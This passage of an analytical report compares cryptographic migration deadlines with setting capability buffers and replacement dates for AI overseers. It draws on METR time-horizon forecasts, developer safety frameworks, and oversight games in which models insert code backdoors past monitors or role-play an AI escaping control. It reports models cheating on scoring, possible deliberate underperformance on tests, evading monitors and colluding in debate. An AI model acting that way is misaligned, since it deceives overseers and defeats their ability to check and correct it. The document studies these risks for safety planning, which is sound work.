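| 2030 | CNSA 2.0 | routers and virtual private networks have moved |
| end of 2030 | M-26-15 | priority systems use post-quantum schemes to agree on keys |
| after 2030 | NIST | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated |
| 2031 | M-26-15 | priority systems use post-quantum signatures |
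| 2033 | CNSA 2.0 | browsers, servers and cloud services use only the new schemes |
| 2035 | M-26-15 | remaining systems have moved |
| after 2035 | NIST | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed |

M-26-15 gives agencies a year longer for signatures than for key agreement. This fits the difference in threat, since attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later, but can't use a quantum computer to forge signatures until they have one. All of these dates depend on a guess about when a quantum computer will be able to break today's schemes. Vought wrote only that one may arrive "in the coming decade".

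### How the schedule was overtaken

A warning from AI companies upset the timetable. While testing unreleased models in the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on, and both told the US government. On 2 December the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum schemes.

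Three days later the companies confirmed their part in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They attributed the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics, not to faulty code. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish critical systems sooner.

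The NSA and two other US agencies wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said such dates "aren't optional".

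On 3 December, less than six weeks after publishing its final timetable, NIST announced that it would soon release a more aggressive one (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

The public does not know which algorithms are affected, how many bits of security they have lost, what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. The companies are also withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has since shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. Outside experts therefore cannot yet measure how much margin remains.

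They have tried to infer the answer from the NSA's guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the agency asks operators to look for every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The wording covers P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves behind most secure web connections, but not RSA. He concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without any new attack.

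Two later pieces of evidence favour Valsorda's reading, though neither confirms it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but he noted that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that Google announced Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256. Johnson adds that some former officials see such moves as preparation for an uncertain future rather than a response to a serious break.

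If Valsorda is right, the attack has advanced faster than predicted by a forecast that many would have called cautious. Lenstra and Verheul's table gives 205 bits as the elliptic-curve key size needed in 2026, even if attacks on curves improve as fast as attacks on RSA. A 256-bit key is 51 bits longer, which should make the attacker's work about 2^25 times greater. But the NSA still accepts P-384 as a stopgap, so a larger key would apparently offset at least part of the loss of security.

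Governments set the official dates with quantum computers in mind, but the dates also helped against the new attacks, which the chosen schemes happen to resist too. Organisations that had already moved to ML-KEM to protect their traffic had little to change there, whatever the discovery turns out to be. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

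### Agility and its costs

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without interrupting the service that uses it. In Mosca's inequality, agility shortens y, the years of migration, and a larger security margin lengthens z, the years until the scheme is broken. An organisation that can replace a scheme in six months needs less warning than one that takes eight years, and can tolerate a larger error in its estimate of z.

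Being able to switch schemes quickly can't replace a security margin when a break also exposes past messages. A company that switches the day after a break protects its future messages, but the attacker can read everything recorded before. Long-lived secrets therefore need a scheme that is already strong enough on the day it is used. For signatures, replacing the scheme quickly can provide most of the protection, provided that users hear about the attack before someone exploits it.

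Vought's memorandum describes what agility requires in practice. Programmers put the choice of algorithm in a configuration file instead of building it into the program, so administrators can change it without waiting for a new release. They use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins and key-management systems that store old and new kinds of key side by side. Protocols let two computers compare the algorithms they support and agree on one.

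That last feature can become a weakness. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the connection interferes with the negotiation so that both computers settle for the weakest scheme they share. In 2015 researchers demonstrated an attack called FREAK, which pushed many browsers and websites back to 512-bit RSA keys, which were left over from 1990s export rules and were by then cheap to factor. Supporting many algorithms therefore helps only if administrators can also switch the old ones off, and Vought tells agencies to make sure they can.

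During a migration, users can combine an old scheme and a new one in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both. For key agreement, the two computers run both schemes and derive the session key from the two results. A hybrid guards against a sudden break of the newer scheme, like that of SIKE, and is already widely available on the web. It also requires more code and computation, and Vought calls it "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

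A replacement also has to exist, and it must not share the weakness of the scheme it replaces. NIST has standardised SLH-DSA, a signature scheme based on hash functions, as a fallback in case the lattice-based scheme ML-DSA is broken. SLH-DSA's signatures are much larger and take longer to produce, so anyone who might need it has to build systems that can handle them. A spare AI overseer would share the weakness of the one it replaces if both had learned from the same examples and missed the same faults.

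Hardware limits how much agility anyone can add later. Hurst advises buyers to ask a vendor, before signing a contract, how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its updates, because the change may require replacing the circuit board. Even with a plan and a deadline, organisations can be very slow. The White House told federal agencies to secure their internet domain names with signatures by December 2009, and almost seventeen years later NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

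Rushing a migration is also risky. Soghoian warns that hurried updates can take important systems down, and compares such a migration to the effort to fix computer dates before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

The new scheme may also be a poor choice. Bellovin recalls that the NSA urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later it advised those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum schemes. If the 256-bit curves are the ones affected in 2026, some organisations that promptly followed the 2005 advice are now worse off than those that stayed with 3,072-bit RSA.

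## Projecting AI capability and setting buffers against it

To set a retirement date for an AI overseer, developers need a quantity to track in the overseen model, as cryptographers count an attacker's operations. They must be able to measure it before deploying the model and project it at least some months ahead. It must also rise with the chance that a bad output gets past the overseer.

### What could play the part of bits

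Effective compute comes closest to bits in form. It is the number of operations developers would have needed to reach a model's performance with an older, fixed set of training methods. If better methods make training three times as efficient, a model trained with 10^25 operations counts as 3 × 10^25. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much effective compute a model will have before it exists. But effective compute is only weakly linked to danger. More of it makes a model better on average, but developers can't infer from it whether the model can hide a flaw in a program. The measure also excludes what a model gains from reasoning for longer after training.

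Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, can measure something closer to the dangerous capability because testers choose the tasks. But the scores are percentages, and nobody knows whether going from 90% to 95% is a larger step than going from 40% to 45%. A benchmark also becomes useless once models get nearly everything right. Combining many benchmarks into one index postpones that problem, but the index still depends on which subjects it covers. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, and a program can check the answers. Learned verifiers matter most for work that no simple program can check, and progress there may have been slower.

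METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete and publishes its method and results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled programmers to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

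A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

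Time horizons, like key bits, are counted in doublings, but doublings of a time horizon are less uniform. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, confirms that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard the task is for AI. It also finds a kink in this relationship between 2 and 30 minutes, so a doubling in that range changes the difficulty by a different amount than a doubling elsewhere.

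The 50% mark also suits oversight poorly. If one harmful success is enough, a developer wants to know which tasks the model can complete once in a hundred attempts. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the same fit determines both its ends and its middle. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but the whole collection had 228 tasks in early 2026.

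### The forecast of March 2025

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Rounding up to one hour, the projected horizon t months later is

h(t) = 1 hour × 2^(t/7)

Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, the old trend gives 2.9 doublings, for a forecast horizon of just over 7 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, or nearly two doublings. On the old trend, models would have reached 27 hours in December 2027. A developer who had an overseer in March 2025 that was adequate for models with horizons up to 27 hours would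 have expected it to last 33 months, but it would have lasted 20.

Most of the error came from using the long-term average growth rate after the pace had changed. METR's original paper also discussed a faster trend among recent models, with a doubling every four months. That rate gives a projection of 32 hours after five doublings, which is too high by only a quarter of a doubling. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so a buffer of two doublings lasts about seven months instead of fourteen.

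Some of the shortfall may come from the tasks rather than the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's change alone is 0.6 of a doubling, about a third of the forecast error. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set with harder tasks.

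The human times are also uncertain. In the January set, people had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the times in the November set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual programmers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%.

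A forecaster can therefore trust the slope more than the level. The slope is enough to estimate how fast models are improving, but setting an overseer's retirement date requires both, because an overseer reaches its limit at a particular level of capability. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level moves that date by more than four months.

### Differences between kinds of work

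The type of work affects the measured horizon even more than the choice of tasks within programming. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That is a difference of five to seven doublings, so a developer overseeing such agents would get a very different answer by using a programming horizon.

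Programming tasks inside companies also differ from METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about the work their staff gave to models. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, a gap of more than five doublings.

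The chart overstates how well models cope with real work, which is an error on the safe side if the concern is what a model might be able to do. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implies. Because the gap is changing, a developer cannot correct for it by dividing every horizon by 33.

Some of the new METR tasks require judgment, and no program can score them. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that no model produced a good enough evaluation, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and that a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend, so there is no forecast yet for an overseer of research plans or safety arguments.

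### Forecasting an upper limit

Setting a buffer requires a forecast of the highest plausible capability, not the most likely one. In November 2025, METR tried to estimate the most that OpenAI might achieve within about six months. It started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model with a measured horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes).

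The evaluators repeatedly drew random samples from their data, and from each sample they calculated a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models, then projected the horizon forward. They started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally. For April 2026 they took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes, or 2.3 doublings above the measured horizon. They expected most other reasonable methods to give less than 20 hours, and used that as their upper bound.

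OpenAI's next models stayed well below METR's bound for April. In February 2026, METR measured time horizons of 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the blog *AGI Progress Journal*. The bound applied only to OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, nearly reached it two months early, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR had made her own forecast of the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to her original median, although the tasks had changed in between.

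| Forecast | Made in | Target | Projected horizon | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | March 2025 | best public model, November 2026 | 7 hours | up to 27 hours |
| Four-month doubling | March 2025 | best public model, November 2026 | 32 hours | up to 27 hours |
| METR's worst case | November 2025 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 13.4 hours | 6.6 hours in February 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | best model, end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | up to 27 hours in November |

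The worst-case forecast held, but a failure might have been hard to detect. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so the evaluators could not have established that a model had passed the 20-hour line. Cryptographers can calculate the resources needed for an attack of 2^128 operations without running it, but evaluators have no similar way to calculate a time horizon beyond their longest tasks. They would need longer tasks, and having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

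### What the 20-hour limit was for

METR chose 20 hours with two dangers in mind: models that make AI research more than ten times faster, and models that can support themselves and avoid shutdown without human help. For a tenfold speed-up, people could spend at most a tenth of the time they would have needed without AI, and in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting a model's code alone takes longer than that. A model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would probably have an 80% horizon of about five hours and fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, so its work would still need a lot of review. METR added that models usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks.

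This reasoned judgment about capability does not include a figure for how strong an overseer has to be. A model could fall far short of a tenfold speed-up and still get a harmful change past a weak monitor. To size the monitor, a developer would need a different limit, based on tests of that monitor.

The measurement also relied on an overseer, because models sometimes cheat on tasks, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 of the attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, or by half a doubling. A monitor that misses cheating therefore makes the model look more capable than it is.

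Underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. A model that recognises a test could fail on purpose, and METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have recognised one. METR found no sign of deliberate failure, but described its own evidence as weak. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate failure. Cryptographers also cannot see an intelligence agency's best attacks, but they can estimate an attacker's capability without the attacker's cooperation, which tests of a model require.

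Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for information. METR assumed that OpenAI's statements about the model's training were true, and relied partly on confidential information to justify the 20-hour bound. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the conclusion about how fast capabilities are growing, but they cannot recompute it with their own assumptions the way they could with Lenstra and Verheul's parameters.

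### How large a buffer would have to be

These errors are large enough to determine how long an assessment can usefully last. Suppose a developer wants an overseer to remain adequate for T months, and assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The overseer must then be able to handle T/3.6 doublings of growth. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so one more doubling is needed for measurement error:

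allowance in doublings = T/3.6 + 1

The last column of the table applies this to a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours.

| Lifetime of the overseer | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Allowance with measurement error | Horizon the overseer must handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 171 hours |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 544 hours |
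| 24 months | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5,500 hours |

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 a year, the conversion that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses for similar projections. An overseer meant to last six months would therefore have to cope with models that can do a month of skilled work. One meant to last two years would have to cope with models that can do projects of nearly three years, and nobody has a set of tasks to test that on.

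Shortening an overseer's lifetime reduces the allowance for growth but not for measurement error. Even if developers replaced the overseer every month, it would need an allowance of about 1.3 doublings, mostly for that error. The formula also assumes steady growth. METR said that its worst case did not cover an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

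Growth may already be less steady than the formula assumes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. If progress becomes twice as fast, a fixed interval between tests will contain twice as many doublings as planned.

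### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The most explicit numerical buffer in a developer's policy was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and promised not to go beyond one without the matching safeguards. Because a model in training could pass a level between two tests, the company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also committed to testing every three months, in case better fine-tuning or tools had made a model more capable.

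Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the alarm level and the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level immediately after a test. By the next test it has four times as much effective compute, and it can grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching the dangerous level. Anthropic said it chose six because the buffer had to exceed the fourfold interval between tests for training to continue while the evaluators worked.

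If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the fourfold increase would take a little over seven months and the sixfold increase a little over nine, so the evaluators would have two months to finish. This is a sound way to relate a buffer to a testing interval, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous a model becomes with six times the effective compute. A model might acquire a dangerous skill over a much smaller increase.

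The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. It also replaced the fixed buffer with an informal forecast of whether further training might change the results before the next round of tests. Under the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Outsiders can verify a calendar interval more easily than a multiple of effective compute, which only the developer can calculate, but a calendar interval needs to be revised more often when progress speeds up.

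### Google DeepMind and the limits of monitoring

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had similar intervals. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its early-warning tests had to include a large enough buffer to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round, but the company didn't specify the buffer's size. In the February 2025 version, it promised regular tests without the fixed intervals.

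That version also introduced a limit on relying on an automated monitor for oversight. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs that the model is working against its developers. DeepMind proposed this safeguard for models that can plan and conceal well enough to get around basic oversight. It also defined a higher capability level, at which a model might undermine human control despite the monitor. At that level the company would need other safeguards, which researchers had yet to develop.

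This is the closest these frameworks come to a rule for retiring an overseer, as cryptographers retire a cipher. It specifies a method of oversight and the kind of capability that would make that method inadequate. It doesn't give a date or show how the monitor's miss rate changes as the model approaches the higher level, and the possible replacements are still only research proposals.

### The safety margin in the EU code

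The European Union uses the term "safety margin" in the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and include a margin in that decision. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty.

The margin has to cover changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It also has to cover error in the assessment, taking into account tests that fail to bring out what a model can do and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Under this provision, a developer who had relied on the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have good reason to allow for an error of two doublings next time. The margin must also allow for safeguards working less well than expected because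 someone, or the model itself, circumvents or disables them.

The code thus requires a margin for the strength of oversight as well as for capability, whereas Anthropic's sixfold buffer covered only capability. But the code gives no number, unit or formula for these margins, and developers justify their own in reports to the EU's AI Office. If one developer allowed for a doubling of the time horizon and another for a fivefold increase in a monitor's miss rate, the Office would have no common scale for comparing them. NIST, by contrast, can compare different encryption schemes with a reference such as AES, though some of the comparisons are disputed.

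### When an assessment expires

METR has tried two ways of limiting how long a conclusion remains valid. The first, in its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, was to cover later models only if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor, o3. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5, or 0.8 of a doubling. GPT-5.2 was 0.9 of a doubling above GPT-5, so by this measure OpenAI had passed that limit by February 2026.

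METR then concluded that the limit was circular, since evaluators have to measure a new model's capability before they know whether the old assessment applies to it. It set a six-month period for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead. A developer can tell from the date whether that assessment has lapsed, although a sudden advance could make it wrong earlier.

| Assessment or policy | Buffer | What calls for a new assessment |
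|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | one step as large as from o3 to GPT-5 | a larger gain in capability |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | horizon of up to 20 hours | six months, or a break in the trend |
| Anthropic, 2023 | sixfold effective compute | a fourfold increase, or three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | enough to last until the next test | a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
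| EU code, 2025 | developer's choice, with reasons | six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

Signatories of the EU code must also update a report earlier if they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that would happen. For instance, a developer could state that an assessment depends on a monitor catching at least 95% of planted sabotage, and lapses if the monitor catches less.

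Unlike NIST's disallowed status, none of these rules bans anything from a set date. When an AI assessment expires, the developer has to repeat it, but the overseer that the assessment relied on can stay in use. Repeating a test can also take longer than planned. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a possible bug forced it to repeat evaluations two days before it sent OpenAI a draft.

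Setting a date for the overseer itself would also require a curve showing how its miss rate changes with the capability gap. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists scaling laws for the effectiveness of automated monitors among the organisation's goals. METR's later guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, treats as separate questions whether a developer's AI agents could do serious harm without being caught and how fast their capabilities are growing.

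## How the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap

Engels and colleagues used games between language models to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. One model, the Guard, plays the overseer, and another, the Houdini, tries to get past it. They express the results in rating points, which a developer could in principle convert into a replacement date.

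### Ratings and odds

Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. For oversight, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating, E_H is the rating of the model trying to defeat it, and p is the chance that the overseer wins. With equal ratings the chance is 50%. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten, so an overseer 400 points ahead wins ten games for each one it loses. The 400 and the 10 are conventions from chess. Only differences between ratings matter, and adding 100 points to everybody would change nothing.

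| Overseer's lead in points | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 512 | 95% |
| 798 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |
| 2,400 | 99.9999% |

Each 120 points of lead doubles the overseer's odds of success, so 120 points correspond roughly to one bit of a key. An overseer with a 99% success rate is less than 7 bits better than a coin toss. An attacker who can search only a millionth of the possible keys has a one-in-a-million chance of success. To hold a model to the same chance, an overseer would need a lead of 2,400 points.

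Engels and colleagues recorded how often each model won as overseer against each of the others. They then fitted two ratings per model, one as overseer and one as the model being overseen, to match all the results as closely as possible.

### From general ability to skill at the game

They next related skill at a game to general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability g₁, a model can't play at all, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line with slope m. Above g₂ there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

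skill = s₁ when g is below g₁

skill = s₁ + m(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

skill = s₂ when g is above g₂

A slope of 0.5 means that 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points of skill at the game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line is a simplification.

They first tried the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed. All three parts of the curve appeared, with the upper plateau starting where models discovered the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models' results were far from the curve. For the oversight games, they used a statistical test to choose between the full curve and simpler versions, because the models did not always cover all three parts.

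### The four oversight games

Engels and colleagues list 14 models, with Arena ratings from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

In Mafia, five of the six players are villagers, and the sixth is secretly the Mafia, who eliminates one villager each night. The villagers act as overseers and try to identify the Mafia. Both sides played better as general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster.

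In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the overseer, acting as judge, picks one. Stronger judges did better on the TruthfulQA question set, but stronger debaters gained nothing because their opponents were also stronger. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither judges nor debaters did much better as they got stronger. Debate relies on the debaters really opposing each other, but capable models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

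Backdoor Code used 225 competition-level programming problems. The overseen model had to alter a correct program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. The overseer reviewed the altered program five times, and the majority verdict counted. Even the strongest models got past the weakest overseers barely half the time, but skill at inserting backdoors rose steeply with general ability, while skill at detecting them hardly rose. The ratings don't account for false alarms, because an overseer that flagged every program would never lose under these rules.

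Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. The overseen model plays an AI that wants to escape, the overseer plays a monitor, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escapes. Each pairing played 50 games. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part. Better overseers won more often, but stronger models did little better than weak ones when playing the AI trying to escape.

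| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Which side gains if both improve equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | steep | less steep | overseer |
| Debate | rising | about flat | overseer |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | steep | overseen model |
| Wargames | rising | about flat | overseer |

### Why slopes matter more than today's win rate

Suppose an overseer leads by 500 points in each of two games and so wins 95% of the time in both. The overseen model's slope is 0.2 in one game and 1.5 in the other. The next model is 250 points better in general ability, and the overseer is unchanged. Its lead falls to 450 points in the first game, where it still wins 93% of the time, and to 125 points in the second, where it wins only 67%. Tests on the current model alone would have shown no difference between the two games.

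The lifetime of a frozen overseer therefore depends on the slope of the overseen model. Halving that slope from 0.2 to 0.1 would double the lifetime. If the overseen model's slope really is flat in Debate and Wargames, an overseer could last through several generations of models. But a slope close to zero is hard to tell from a small positive one. Engels and colleagues call the escapees' rating in Wargames mostly constant in their paper, but in their blog post they describe it as rising more slowly than the overseers'.

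When developers improve both sides equally, the difference between the slopes determines whether oversight becomes more or less likely to succeed. OpenAI comes close to this case. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how the company's code reviewer checks every change that OpenAI staff propose. The reviewer and the code generator are both part of the same Codex model, so the gap in general ability is zero for code that Codex writes. With slopes like those in Backdoor Code, the reviewer would start well ahead but still lose some of its lead with every new version.

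The slope in Backdoor Code is steep because stronger models more often succeeded in writing a backdoor that worked, and a failed attempt counted as a win for the overseer. The overseer missed about the same share of working backdoors however capable the model that wrote them. If future models can nearly always write a working backdoor, they will have little left to gain this way, and the slope should flatten unless they also learn to hide backdoors better. A developer who extended the measured line would then predict that the overseer would fail sooner than it actually would.

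### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might manage a much stronger model with help from models in between. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If that one passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that a chain of n checks holds is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p comes from the Elo formula. Engels and colleagues space the models evenly in general ability. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, which improves the odds of each check, but also adds another place where the chain can fail.

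If both slopes are 1, the product simplifies. Let D be the total gap in general ability and L the lead that the overseer has when the two sides are equally capable:

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400))^(−n)

For example, if D = 500 and L = 500, a single check has to cover the whole gap, which cancels the overseer's lead and leaves a 50% chance of successful oversight.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of passing each step | Chance that the chain holds |
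|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 250 | 81% | 65% |
| 3 | 333 | 87% | 66% |
| 4 | 375 | 90% | 65% |

Three steps are best here, and adding a fourth would slightly lower the chance of success. Engels and colleagues show that, for games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps for a gap of D points approaches D × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points. With a gap of 1,500 points, nine steps would be best. If the overseen side is at least as good at the game as an equally capable overseer, one step is always best, because each additional check would be more likely to fail than to succeed.

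They then applied the product to the lines they had fitted for the four games, choosing the best number of steps each time. That number grew with the gap for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code it rose to two and then fell to one, because the overseen model's steeper line eventually overtakes the overseer's. The next table gives the results at a gap of 400 Arena points. The last two columns show the lead that would give the same odds in a single check, and how it compares with the 798 points needed for 99%.

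| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Equivalent lead | Points short of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | −323 | 1,121 |
| Debate | 51.7% | +12 | 786 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | −382 | 1,180 |
| Wargames | 9.4% | −394 | 1,192 |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, though a judge who chose between two answers at random would be right half the time. Mafia and Wargames have success rates below 14% even though their slopes favour the overseer, so a good slope does little to help a chain whose first overseer starts from too weak a position. According to Engels and colleagues, the chance of success is close to zero by the time the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

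Each check in a chain also has to be more reliable than the chain as a whole. For a chain of three checks to succeed 99% of the time, each check has to succeed 99.67% of the time, which takes a lead of 990 points instead of the 798 needed for 99%.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes one check is then a loyal overseer. The experiments tested only single steps. If a model with bad intentions passes the first check, it may let through every later model that shares those intentions.

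Developers would also have to repeat the oversight for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the accumulated risk as a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control throughout has fallen to one half. If oversight has a 99% chance of success in each generation, the half-life is 69 generations, or 34 years with a new generation every six months. At 95%, it is about 14 generations, or 7 years. At 51.7%, the success rate for Debate, it is about one generation.

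### A replacement schedule in rating points

The following calculation is an illustration. The growth rates are invented, and only the Elo formula comes from the research.

A developer deploys an overseer that succeeds 99% of the time, and the developer will tolerate a decline to 95%. Those success rates require leads of 798 and 512 points, so the overseer can lose 287 points of its lead (the figures are rounded). The overseen model gains 250 points of general ability a year, and its slope is 0.8, so it gains 200 points a year at defeating the overseer. If the overseer doesn't improve, its lead will fall to the minimum in 17 months. Building and testing a replacement takes six months, so work has to begin by month 11. The six months correspond to y, the migration time, in Mosca's inequality.

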